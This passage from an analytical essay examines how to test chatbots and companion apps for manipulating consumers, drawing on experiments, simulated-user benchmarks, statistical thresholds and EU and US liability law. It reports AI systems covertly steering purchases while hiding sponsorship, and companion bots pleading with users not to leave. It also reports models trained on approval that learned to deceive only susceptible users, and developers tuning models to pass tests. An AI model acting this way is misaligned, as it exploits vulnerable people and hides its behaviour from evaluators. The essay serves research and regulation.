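| Promoted in the same way, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoted by a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

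The Google DeepMind study counted a participant convinced by a sound argument the same as one convinced by a scare tactic. Sponsoring books at random avoids this problem. The sponsored books were on average no better than the others, so their quality cannot explain why participants chose them so often. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, so a tester who only checked facts would have missed most of the steering. The techniques most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly.

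The participants are also a good approximation of the average consumer. All of them read e-books at least one or two days a week, and the researchers turned away the roughly 65% of applicants who did not. The participants therefore knew the product and resemble an e-book shop's ordinary customers. The labels gave them the information that consumer law usually relies on, yet the share who gave in fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If more than half of a company's customers gave in after a warning, the company could hardly argue that only careless people did so.

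The main weakness is that little was at stake. Participants paid nothing for the book, and when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, between 61% and 70% took the dollar. Those whom the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep their book as anyone else. They may have been content with it, and the UCPD does not require the buyer to be worse off. But when they learned about the promotion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so the information mattered to at least some of them.

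Zac and Gal gave 265 laboratory participants 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend, so spending more left them with less money. One group used ordinary search, and the others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. All the chatbot groups spent more than the search group, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more on average. The items the groups bought did not differ meaningfully in their Amazon ratings, a rough measure of quality.

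The reference person is again a typical participant, but here the legal standards lead to different conclusions. Even the ordinary chatbots raised spending, partly by drawing attention to well-known brands, which few people would call manipulative. Chatbot users also trusted their tool less than search users trusted theirs, so a relationship of trust does not explain the result. An authority could still argue that the steering version distorted the average shopper's decision, because it cost them roughly 7% of their budget with no measurable benefit.

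### An adult who has just met the companion

De Freitas and colleagues' figure of 37.4% for manipulative replies to goodbyes comes from an audit with no human users. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, exchanging four rounds of small talk with the app before saying goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average excludes Flourish, a wellness app that produced no manipulative replies. Because every simulated user was new to the app, the manipulative replies cannot have depended on anything the app had learned about that user's weaknesses.

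The researchers then ran experiments with people. In the first, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and chose a farewell message, and the companion replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants who got the neutral goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds. Participants stayed longest, for 98 seconds, when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say.

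Guilt did not explain the extra time in any condition, which matters for the plea in the goodbye example because that plea is designed to make the user feel guilty. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to have little effect, because it usually arises in close relationships and these participants had known the companion for 15 minutes. Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, and anger led them to write more in reply to the manipulative messages. In a coded sample of the continued conversations, about three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving.

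A second experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 adults compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes before the goodbye. The length made no difference, but the researchers tested only the hint about one more thing to say, which relies on curiosity. The result is therefore weak evidence about a plea that relies on attachment, and a ten-minute difference is weak evidence about the effect of a year of use. The reference person in both experiments is an adult who has just met the companion, much like the ordinary adult who downloaded the app last week.

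In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it. Those who read the hint that had kept people longest were no more likely to want to quit the app, warn others or hold the company liable than those who read a neutral goodbye. They recognised the hint as more manipulative but were not much bothered by it. Regulators who rely on complaints would therefore probably hear about the clumsy pleas but not about the more effective hint.

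### Models that pick their targets

Another problem is that a model may manipulate only the people who are susceptible to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

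This makes it harder to measure propensity without knowing who the users are. A tester can judge each transcript in isolation, but the rate of manipulation across transcripts depends on who took part. A model like the ones Williams and Carroll trained would look almost harmless in a benchmark whose simulated users were all robust. In a general sample, its manipulative replies would be rare enough to be mistaken for occasional errors.

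The experiment showed that this kind of targeting can emerge from training, but it used simulated users and feedback that the models could easily exploit. It did not show that any commercial model behaves this way. Later evidence from real use is partly reassuring. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for severe "disempowerment", which it defines as influence so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's judgement. It found the potential for this in about one conversation in 10,000 to one in 1,000, depending on the subject.

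Anthropic also found that the users involved often asked Claude repeatedly for guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions, and that users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably. Williams and Carroll were worried about this kind of feedback because a developer who trained on approval would reward such exchanges. The analysis suggests that the people at risk are more like the man who confided in his companion for a year than like the average consumer, though it does not show that Claude had learned to seek out susceptible people.

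### Simulated vulnerable users

Several benchmarks from 2026 address this gap by having a second language model play a particular kind of user over a longer conversation. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios, and its simulated users have specific profiles and psychological vulnerabilities. *CoMPASS* (November 2026) tests whether models encourage parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond like the one a fan may feel with a celebrity. It combines four personas with five ways of escalating the conversation, some of which draw on emotional vulnerability. Each combination is run five times on each of eight models, for a total of 800 transcripts of up to 12 exchanges.

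In *CoMPASS*, the simulated user pushes for closeness and a judge scores how far the model resists at each turn. In the goodbye example, the companion does the pushing. A model could politely decline every declaration of love and still plead with users not to leave at bedtime, so a good score would not show whether it manipulates lonely people.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the largest of these benchmarks. It tests ten models on more than 800 behaviours in 48,540 simulated conversations, with a teenage and an adult version of every scenario. In emotional conversations, models avoided asking for continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. They were 20 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to give emotional support without signs of encouraging dependency.

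The 1.7% figure should be read with some caution. The accompanying paper, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), explains that the simulated user has a hidden adversarial goal and plans each message to steer the model towards it. MIT Media Lab therefore says the scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. When nearly every model fails a criterion nearly every time, the criterion may also be counting harmless follow-up questions as failures.

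Of these evaluations, ImpactBench's teenage scenarios come closest to the vulnerable-consumer standard, because they test behaviour towards a group that the law already recognises. Their weakness, which the KIDS Act shares, is that they treat everyone from 13 to 17 as one group. MIT Media Lab's form for outside contributors is more flexible. Contributors state what information the model has about the user from earlier conversations and, separately, what is true of the user but hidden from the model. A contributor could write one scenario in which a widow has mentioned her husband's death, to test how a model uses that information, and another in which she has not, to test whether its standard behaviour is safe for someone whose grief is hidden from it. The contributor also writes the judge's yes-or-no question, and so chooses the legal standard, probably without meaning to.

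None of this covers a relationship of trust. Twelve exchanges take up only part of an evening, which is too short to build one. A tester could give a model an invented history of a year's conversations, which would at least show whether the model behaves differently towards an apparently long-standing user. The post about HumaneBench mentions a discussion of simulating a year of interaction for this purpose. But such a test would measure only the model's propensity to manipulate, because a simulated user has no real trust or savings to exploit.

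### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Google DeepMind ran its study's policy conversations with both real and simulated participants, and the model used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with the simulated ones. When instructed to manipulate, it used them in 64.5% of replies to simulated participants and 30.3% of replies to real ones. Without the instructions, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two groups behave. They had assigned each simulated participant a level of resistance, and a model may use more manipulative techniques on a stubborn participant than on a crowd worker who wants to finish the task.

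Most other comparisons concern practical tasks, such as customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks and found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. More capable models were not necessarily better at imitating people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) made a comparison with real purchase outcomes, and its title suggests a similar problem. An overly agreeable simulated user would be a poor subject for testing whether people give in to sales pressure.

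The errors also vary between groups, which is worse for a test about vulnerable groups. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were too polite, and their results were furthest from those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Telling the simulator to be less polite improved the match for these groups but worsened it for Nigerian participants and speakers of standard American English. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that evaluations with simulated users can obscure differences between demographic groups.

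*Ψ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models adapt their influence to a client's personality, has the same limitation. Its simulated clients do not fully cover differences in education, digital literacy, income or culture, and it screens out highly sensitive topics. These limits are sensible for a benchmark of helpful advice, but they exclude many of the people and subjects that a test based on vulnerability would need.

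Changing one trait of a simulated person may also change others. Suppose a tester runs the same conversation with a married woman and a widow, and the widow buys the paid plan more often. The model playing the widow may have portrayed her as older, poorer and less used to technology, and any of these differences could explain the extra purchases. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that this confounding turns an apparent experiment on simulated users into an observational study. The tester could also specify age and income, but could not list every trait that a language model associates with widows.

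Simulated users are better for eliciting manipulation from a model than for predicting how real people would respond to it. If a companion chatbot pleads with a simulated widow not to leave, the model has actually produced the plea, and a developer can remove that behavior without knowing whether a real widow would have stayed. But if the simulated widow buys a plan, that purchase is only a language model's prediction of what a real widow would do. *CogManip* acknowledges that its simulated users may miss the emotional fluctuations, irrationality and resistance of real people, and a finding of material distortion would depend on those reactions.

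### Recruiting vulnerable people

Evaluators need human participants to learn how people react to manipulation, but it is hard to justify exposing those most at risk. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They used invented funds and supplements, put only small bonuses at stake, and required participants to show that they understood a final debriefing. The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and an ethical experiment must avoid causing any, so it is difficult to test for a breach. Evaluators have to measure a small effect and argue about how much it would grow.

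Deception adds to the difficulty. Salvi and colleagues hid the sponsorship from most participants, though they recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. A bereaved woman could give the same consent without foreseeing how it would feel to learn that a researcher had scripted the companion's plea, and a debriefing video might not help.

The Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of American research ethics that Akbulut and colleagues cite, calls for special protection for people with diminished autonomy. But grief does not make someone incapable of consent, and if researchers exclude all bereaved people, companies will go on selling them products that nobody has tested on anyone like them. Those customers then become the test subjects, without having consented and without being debriefed.

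Excluding vulnerable people is also hard. After the first farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, several participants discussed the chatbot on Reddit. One wrote that the chatbot had reminded them of a former girlfriend who threatened to kill herself if they left. Any sample of a thousand adults will include people who have lost a partner or escaped an abusive one, and researchers who do not ask about such experiences cannot protect them.

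Some designs carry less risk. Researchers could ask bereaved people to assess a transcript instead of having the conversation themselves, although the farewell experiments suggest that people's opinions of a message don't reliably predict its effect. They could recruit people whose loss is several years old, who would probably be less easily hurt but also less easily swayed. They could also begin with very mild messages and stop at the first sign of distress, which would protect participants but miss the strongest effects.

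Removing a suspect practice is a better option than introducing it. A company whose companion app already sends users pleading messages at bedtime could withhold them from a randomly chosen half of its users for a month. Nobody would face more pressure than before, and the comparison would include people who had used the app for a year. With users' permission, the company could separately analyze those who had told the companion about a recent loss. The study would need the company's cooperation, and an ethics committee might reasonably ask why the company did not stop the messages for the other half too.

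## Turning each standard into a test and a threshold

A company can measure how much its pleading messages change behaviour by withholding them from half of its users. It still has to decide whose behaviour counts and how large a change is too large. Each legal standard suggests a different quantity to measure, and a model can easily pass under one standard and fail under another.

### Choosing a baseline

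Under the average consumer standard, a tester measures how much more often typical users buy something because of the way the model sells it. Nobody can have the same conversation twice, so the tester randomly assigns people to talk to either the tested model or a neutral chatbot. The effect is the share of people who buy from the tested model minus the share who buy from the neutral chatbot.

The neutral chatbot should differ from the tested model only in how it sells. It gives the same facts and the same price, mentions the upgrade once, answers questions about it and lets people leave when they say goodbye. Akbulut and colleagues used cards instead of a neutral chatbot, so their figures include the effect of conversation itself. A company could fairly object if a test counted the convenience of asking questions as manipulation.

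A neutral chatbot is still a strict baseline, because consumer law lets traders persuade people. A chatbot that honestly explains the advantages of an upgrade will probably sell more than one that only mentions it. Testers could therefore add a third arm, with a chatbot instructed to promote the upgrade openly without misleading or pressuring anyone. The gap between this honest seller and the tested model would be a better estimate of manipulation. One condition in Akbulut and colleagues' study comes close. They told the model not to deceive participants or invent misinformation, but they also gave it a covert goal, which an honest seller would not have.

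The tester should assign whole conversations to each arm, not single replies. A plea that looks harmless in one reply may work only because of what the chatbot said ten minutes earlier. The FTC (1983) also judges adverts as a whole in its policy statement on deception, quoting a court's phrase about viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

The vulnerable consumer standard uses the same calculation, but everyone in both arms belongs to the vulnerable group. Comparing vulnerable users with other users would be a mistake. Bereaved people, for example, may buy more companionship than others from any chatbot, even a neutral one, so a higher purchase rate among them does not show that the tested model manipulated them.

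### An invented example

In an invented example, a neutral chatbot sells an upgrade to 10% of users, both overall and within a vulnerable group that makes up 5% of users. The tested model sells it to 30% of the vulnerable group and 10% of everyone else, so its overall rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%, or 11%.

The tester fails any model that raises sales by more than five percentage points. The model passes on the pooled figure, because it raises sales by only one point overall. It fails in the vulnerable group, where it raises sales by 20 points. If the app had a million users, the model would make 10,000 extra sales, all to the 50,000 people in the vulnerable group.

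The two comparisons also need very different numbers of people. A standard formula gives the number needed in each arm, $n$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the purchase rates the tester expects in the two arms. The two $z$ values depend on the error rates the tester accepts. For 5% significance and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. With these settings, the test will show a difference one time in 20 when none exists and will detect a difference of the expected size four times in five.

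For all users, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0979) / 0.01², or about 14,700 people per arm. For the vulnerable group, it is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.2², or about 59 members per arm. If the tester recruits people at random, only one in 20 belongs to the group, so each arm needs about 1,180 people to include enough members, which is still less than a tenth of the number needed for the comparison across all users.

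Showing that an effect exceeds the threshold takes a larger sample than detecting it. To show that the effect on the group is above five points, the tester replaces the 0.2 in the formula with 0.15, the distance between the expected effect and the threshold, which raises the requirement to about 105 group members per arm. Showing that the pooled effect is below five points takes about 920 people per arm. Detecting the one-point pooled effect would take 14,700 per arm, but that may be unnecessary if the threshold is five points.

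A model passes only if the test provides evidence that its effect is below the threshold. Finding no significant difference is not enough. If a tester recruited 59 ordinary users per arm and found a one-point rise, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the threshold. If that result counted as a pass, a developer could get almost any model through by testing it on too few people.

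### Why a mean is not the average consumer

The 11% in the example is an average across users, most of whom have a 10% chance of buying and some a 30% chance. No individual user has an 11% chance. In *Purely Creative* (2012), the ECJ quotes the UCPD's instruction to determine the average consumer's "typical reaction". The typical user in the example does not react to the tested model's sales technique. The mean effect of one point slightly overstates the effect on that user and greatly understates the effect on the vulnerable group.

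Two models can also have the same mean effect but spread it very differently across users. One might raise every user's chance of buying by six points, and another might raise it by 60 points for a tenth of users and not at all for the rest. Both would fail a five-point threshold for the mean, but only the first affects the typical user.

Replacing the mean with the median would not help. When users decide whether to buy something, the median user does not buy as long as fewer than half of users do. A model could raise the share of users who buy from 10% to 49% without changing the median user's decision.

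The more important difference is that judges decide how careful the average consumer ought to be. Any random sample includes some people who are less careful than that, so the sample's average reaction is not the standard a judge applies.

*Bringing Down the Average* (Cohen, 2020) argues that most judges in the US and the EU imagine a consumer closer to a perfectly rational actor than to a real shopper. Cohen wants judges to assume a consumer less sophisticated than themselves, and to adjust for people's financial literacy, biases and situation. If Cohen is right about judges, companies will often be able to argue that a measured effect came from people the court would consider careless. The paper predates *Compass Banca*, so some judges may have become more realistic since.

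A tester can make that argument easier to settle by giving participants a short task before the conversation to measure how carefully they read an offer. The tester could then report the effect separately for those who did reasonably well. If these careful readers also bought the upgrade far more often from the tested model than from the neutral chatbot, the company could hardly blame carelessness. The task has to come first because the model might distract people, and a later task would then exclude the people it had affected most.

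One test result cannot cover every product either. Hinrichs and De Hert cite a trademark case in which the Court of Justice accepted that consumers' attention varies with the type of goods or services. People probably read the terms of a loan more carefully than those of a cheap upgrade, so testing how a model sells upgrades does not establish how it would sell loans.

### Measuring reliance

A relationship of trust develops over time, so the tester has to compare the model's influence on new users with its influence on the same users later. Suppose the people in the first example were all new users, and the tester follows them for a year. By then, 18% of the tested model's users buy the upgrade, while the neutral chatbot's rate is still 10%. The model's effect has grown from one point to eight, so it passed the five-point threshold at the start but now fails it.

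This comparison works only if the tester also follows people who stop using the chatbot. Of every 1,000 new users of the tested model, 110 would accept the upgrade and 890 would refuse. If 390 of those who would refuse get bored and leave, the acceptance rate would rise from 11% to 18% (110 of the remaining 610) without anyone becoming easier to influence. A company that tests only its current long-term users cannot tell whether the rate rose because users came to trust the chatbot more or because people who would have refused left.

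The other measurement is based on the role of independent advice in equity. The tester randomly chooses half of the long-term users and sends them to an outside source before they can accept the upgrade. The source might be a consumer organisation's page that explains what the upgrade does and who benefits from it. If 11% of these users accept, compared with 18% of those who go straight to the offer, the acceptance rate with advice is about 61% of the rate without it. The tester needs roughly 390 long-term users in each group to detect a fall of this size.

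Because users were randomly assigned to see the outside source, the seven-point fall shows that the referral changed what people did. At least seven in every 100 long-term users would accept without the referral and refuse with it. The true number may be higher, because advice can also persuade people to buy. If the referral turned nine in 100 against the upgrade and two in favour of it, the fall would still be seven points.

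The seven points do not prove that the model's influence was undue. Any extra step before a purchase loses some customers, whoever is selling. The outside source might also have been unfairly negative, or mentioned a useful fact that an honest seller could have overlooked. To separate these explanations, the tester could have another group wait equally long without advice, and send the neutral chatbot's users to the same source.

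If the referral reduces the neutral chatbot's sales from 10% to 8%, two of the seven points probably reflect the referral itself, and the other five have something to do with the tested model. This result is more convincing but expensive to get, because detecting a five-point gap between the two drops in sales takes about 1,280 people in each of four arms, all of whom must have used a chatbot for a long time.

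The seven-point difference also does not prove that the 11% who still accepted had decided freely. Ms Thorne signed her agreement against her solicitor's advice, and the man who has confided in his companion for a year might read the outside page and then ask the companion about it. A high survival rate can mean that the upgrade is good or that users rely very heavily on the model, so the tester should report it together with the growth in the model's influence.

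The figures are also weak evidence about any one user. They imply that at least 39% of users who accept the upgrade without advice would have refused it after advice. That share of the model's sales is large enough to justify a close look at the model. But a judge deciding whether advice would probably have changed a particular user's mind would need to know more about that user.

### Percentages in deception cases

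The five-point threshold is invented too, and courts offer limited help in choosing a real one. In the case about the six-grain eggs, the German court asked whether it could express the required proportion of misled consumers as a percentage. The Court of Justice (1998) declined to name one and left the figure to national courts.

The Court of Justice also recalled an earlier case in which a dealer had advertised cars as new although they had already been registered for import. The advert could be misleading if the truth would have deterred "a significant number of consumers" from buying, but the Court did not say how many that was.

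The UCPD's blacklist bans some practices without requiring any effect on consumers. *Purely Creative* concerned companies that told people they had won a prize but charged them to claim it. The ECJ held that the ban applied even if claiming the prize cost no more than a postage stamp, and authorities did not have to count how many people had paid.

American practice has produced more numbers, but still no rule. The FTC's "significant minority" of misled consumers must be more than "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience, a phrase from a 1963 case about a swimming aid advertised as invisible. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) collected the survey figures from decades of cases.

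| Case | Disputed advertising | Survey figure | Did the FTC find it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes Pharmacal (1952) | Arthritis remedy | 9% | Yes |
| Benrus Watch (1964) | Price tickets on watches | 14% | Yes |
| Firestone (1972) | Safety of tyres | About 15% | Yes |
| Firestone (1972) | Another claim about tyres | 1.4% | No |
| Bristol-Myers (1975) | Antiperspirant that leaves no residue | 2–4% | No |
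| Thompson Medical (1984) | Pain-relief cream | 17–38% | Yes |

Firestone had offered its survey as a defence because 85% of interviewees had not understood the advert as the FTC alleged. The appeal court focused on the other 15%, and said it would find it hard to overturn the FTC's decision if the advert misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. Preston and Richards note that the percentages in successful cases later rose, and that by the 1980s nobody at the FTC seemed keen to defend a figure as low as 9%.

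Two commissioners who dissented from the FTC's 1983 policy statement came closest to giving a threshold. They wrote that the agency had never set a minimum share of consumers who must be deceived, but that 20% or 25% would generally be substantial. A smaller share could be enough if the deception might cause physical injury or a large financial loss. The majority, which wanted to protect only consumers who act reasonably, gave no figure.

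A benchmark designer should not simply copy the 20%, because it is the share of people who took a false meaning from an advert, while the five points in the example are a rise in purchases. An advert could mislead 20% of viewers but change the decisions of only 2%. A model could also raise sales by 20 points without giving anyone a false belief, for instance by making buyers feel guilty.

Survey figures also depend on how the interviewer asks the question. In one case that Preston and Richards discuss, a company sold sweaters labelled "Cashmora", with "No cashmere" in smaller print. When interviewers asked people what they thought of the sweater, 12% mentioned cashmere, compared with 22% when they asked what it was made of. A benchmark that fixes the threshold but lets developers word the questions would therefore give them a good deal of influence over the result.

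The advertising industry once proposed a baseline for confusion. In a study that an advertising association funded, 2,700 people in 12 shopping centres watched short television clips and judged whether statements about them were true or false. They were wrong 30% of the time. The industry argued that people misunderstand 30% of everything, so the FTC should blame an advertiser only for confusion above that level. An advert that misled 40% of viewers would count as misleading 10%.

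Preston and Richards show that this confuses misunderstanding an advert, which means believing it says something it doesn't, with being deceived by it, which means believing something false about the product. If an advert says that a useless pill cures arthritis, and everyone understands and believes it, then everyone has been deceived even though nobody has misunderstood. Subtracting 30% would excuse part of that deception, although none of it came from misunderstanding.

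The industry was still right that a baseline is needed, because some people misunderstand any advert. Some people also buy from any chatbot, so a tester should not count every purchase as an effect of manipulation. The baseline must come from a neutral version of the same conversation. A flat deduction based on unrelated conversations would understate manipulation by some models and overstate it by others.

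The dissenting commissioners' exception for serious harm is the most useful part of these precedents. Suppose a neutral chatbot persuades one user in 1,000 to hand over their life savings, and the tested model persuades one in 100. The difference is only 0.9 percentage points, so the model would easily pass a test with a five-point threshold, although it ruins ten times as many users. A sensible benchmark would set a lower threshold for decisions that could do more harm or are harder to reverse.

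### False alarms and misses

Every threshold produces some false alarms, in which a harmless model fails, and some misses, in which a manipulative one passes. A benchmark screens models before anyone has been hurt. After a false alarm, the developer has to read transcripts, repeat the test and perhaps remove some harmless warmth from the model, whereas a miss may lead the developer to release a manipulative model to millions of people.

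A regulator's false alarm is more serious, because it punishes a company that did nothing wrong. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the DFA. Other companies might respond to an unjustified fine by making their chatbots colder. A regulator's miss also leaves users unprotected, but the regulator can usually gather more evidence and try again.

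This trade-off has a simple formula. Let $q$ be the probability that a model is manipulative, given all the evidence, and let $C_F$ and $C_M$ be the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Acting against the model has the lower expected cost if

$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm for a benchmark's users, the benchmark should flag a model once the probability passes 10%. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss for a regulator, the regulator should wait until the probability passes 75%. These ratios are invented, and a regulator dealing with suicides would choose a very different one from a regulator dealing with cheap upgrades. For ordinary purchases, though, screening a model should probably require less evidence than punishing its provider.

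When a test uses a 5% significance level, well over 5% of the models it flags may still be harmless. Suppose ten models out of 100 are manipulative, and a test flags 80% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. On average it flags eight manipulative models and between four and five harmless ones, so more than a third of the flags are wrong. A developer can test again, but a regulator should not fine anyone based on one such result.

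Benchmark designers and regulators can share one threshold and still draw different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a test with 59 vulnerable users per arm shows a rise of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, is about 6 to 34 points. A regulator could require the whole interval to lie above five points to treat the effect as proven. Benchmark designers could require the whole interval to lie below five points to pass a model. An interval that includes five points would call for more testing.

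Under this rule, a benchmark needs large samples. To have an 80% chance of clearing a model that has no effect on the vulnerable group, the tester needs about 565 members of the group per arm, nearly ten times as many as it takes to detect the 20-point effect. Recruiting that many recently bereaved people would be difficult and ethically questionable. A benchmark designer may have to accept a wider margin of error for small groups, and should say so in the results.

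The FTC considers market incentives when it decides which cases to bring. Its 1983 statement says it will look closely before bringing a case over a product that is cheap, often bought and easy for consumers to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to mislead. A companion subscription is cheap and renews every month, but its users cannot easily tell whether the companion has influenced them, so the FTC has less reason for caution.

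### Testing many groups

The invented model failed because the tester knew which group to examine. A tester who does not know might examine 20 groups, such as widowed people, teenagers, night-shift workers and people in debt. If the groups do not overlap and the model has no effect on any of them, testing each at the 5% significance level still gives a 64% chance of at least one significant difference, and about a 40% chance that the model seems to sell too much to at least one group.

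A raw threshold makes this worse. With 59 people per arm and no real effect, chance alone will produce a rise of more than five points about one time in five. A benchmark that fails a model whenever any of 20 groups shows such a rise would fail nearly every harmless model.

The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of groups, so each of the 20 comparisons uses 0.25% instead of 5%. Detecting the 20-point effect then requires about 112 people per arm in each group, up from 59. Since the required sample less than doubles, the risk of false alarms is a weak reason to test only the pooled figure.

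Testers should also name the groups before they see the data. A tester who searches the results for whichever users bought most might find a group such as left-handed people who write at night. The pattern would probably be an accident, and it would be hard to persuade a court that these users are a clearly identifiable group under Article 5(3) of the UCPD. If an unexpected group does stand out, the tester can recruit new members of it and run the comparison again. A real effect should reappear, which is unlikely if the first result was an accident.

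Naming groups in advance also has a drawback, because the model may exploit a weakness that nobody has thought of and that a list based on the law's categories would miss. One compromise is to split the participants in half, search the first half freely for affected groups, and test only the strongest candidates in the second half. This requires more people, but it can find unexpected groups with less risk of mistaking chance results for real effects.

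### Tuning models to the test

Once a benchmark influences sales or releases, developers have a reason to raise their scores with the least effort, and the pooled figure is especially easy to improve. If the developer in the example made the model slightly worse at selling to most users, so that 9% of them bought the upgrade, the overall rate would fall to 10.05%. The model would look almost identical to the neutral chatbot while still selling the upgrade to 30% of the vulnerable group.

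A fixed threshold can also encourage companies to manipulate users up to the limit. A company that knows it will fail at five points may adjust its model until it raises vulnerable users' purchases by 4.9, the most profitable result that still passes. Publishing the measured effect alongside the pass or fail would reveal this, and a rival with an effect of half a point could advertise the difference.

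Developers can tune propensity scores in a different way, by training a model to avoid the listed techniques. The score will then improve even if users are no freer. Since propensity is a poor guide to efficacy, a developer who reports a lower propensity score should also have to show that efficacy has not risen.

Benchmark designers can make tuning harder by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. This works less well for tests with simulated users, since a model may learn to recognise their stilted writing. Evidence from after release is the hardest to tune. If a companion app raises purchases among bereaved users by one point in the benchmark but by 15 points in a randomised comparison on the live service, the benchmark score should no longer count in the app's favour.

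## Who is liable and what must be proved

A companion app that fails a manipulation test has not necessarily broken any law. To hold the company liable, an authority or a user has to bring a case, prove what the relevant law requires and overcome the company's defences. Besides consumer law, the AI Act and equity, a claimant may be able to use product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

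| | Consumer law (UCPD) | AI Act, Article 5 | Equity | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Authorities, consumers and consumer organisations | Authorities, and consumer organisations through collective actions | The person who made the gift or contract | Anyone who suffers an injury or other covered damage |
| What they must prove | An unfair practice and, for compensation, a resulting loss | A banned practice, material distortion and significant harm | Undue influence or unconscionable conduct | A defect, damage and a causal link |
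| The company's likely answer | The relevant average consumer would have resisted | The persuasion was honest, or the harm was not significant | The user decided freely | The product was as safe as people may expect, or something else caused the damage |
| Remedy | Orders, fines, compensation, price reductions, ending the contract | Orders and fines | The court undoes the transaction | Compensation |

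The user's loss largely determines which of these is most useful. A user who has lost only subscription fees has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, while equity offers little for harm to health.

### Fines and refunds in consumer law

National authorities enforce the UCPD, and national law largely determines the fines. When authorities from several countries pursue an infringement together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. The actual fine can be much lower. Under the UCPD, authorities should consider, among other things, how serious and widespread the infringement was, what the trader gained, and what it did to repair the damage.

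The Commission currently coordinates such cases but cannot enforce the rules itself (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). The DFA and a parallel regulation on cooperation between authorities would let it do so. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the more important reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, because the Commission can only enforce provisions that apply directly. In the cases it takes, it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, €200 million of it in the countries concerned, 4% of regional turnover is €8 million and 6% of worldwide turnover is €60 million.

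The Commission could handle only "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The existing cooperation rules define these as practices likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps this definition, national authorities would still handle cases against a companion app with users in only a few countries.

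None of these fines go to the user. Article 11a of the UCPD, which has applied since May 2022, gives consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Member states can set conditions on these remedies. The user has to prove that the practice was unfair and that it caused their loss. The bereaved woman in the goodbye example might prove that the plea made her subscribe and still lose if the court decided that the average consumer would have ignored it.

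Few people would go to court over three monthly fees of €15. Under a 2020 directive, approved consumer organisations can bring a collective action for many users, seeking an order to stop the practice, compensation, or both. If 100,000 users each recovered €45, the company would owe €4.5 million. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique wants the EU to strengthen these actions and make it easier for victims of AI systems to prove their case. Collective actions also suit the available evidence, because an experiment on thousands of users is better evidence of how a practice affects a company's customers as a group than of how it affected any one of them.

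In the United States, consumers cannot sue under the federal law that the FTC enforces. The FTC can order a company to stop violating that law, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main shortcut for winning refunds in federal court. State consumer laws therefore matter more, because state attorneys general can sue under them, and in many states consumers can too.

### Fines without damages under the AI Act

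A company that breaches Article 5 of the AI Act faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. Anyone can complain to the national authority responsible for the Act, but the Act gives users no right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people prove claims for harm caused by AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

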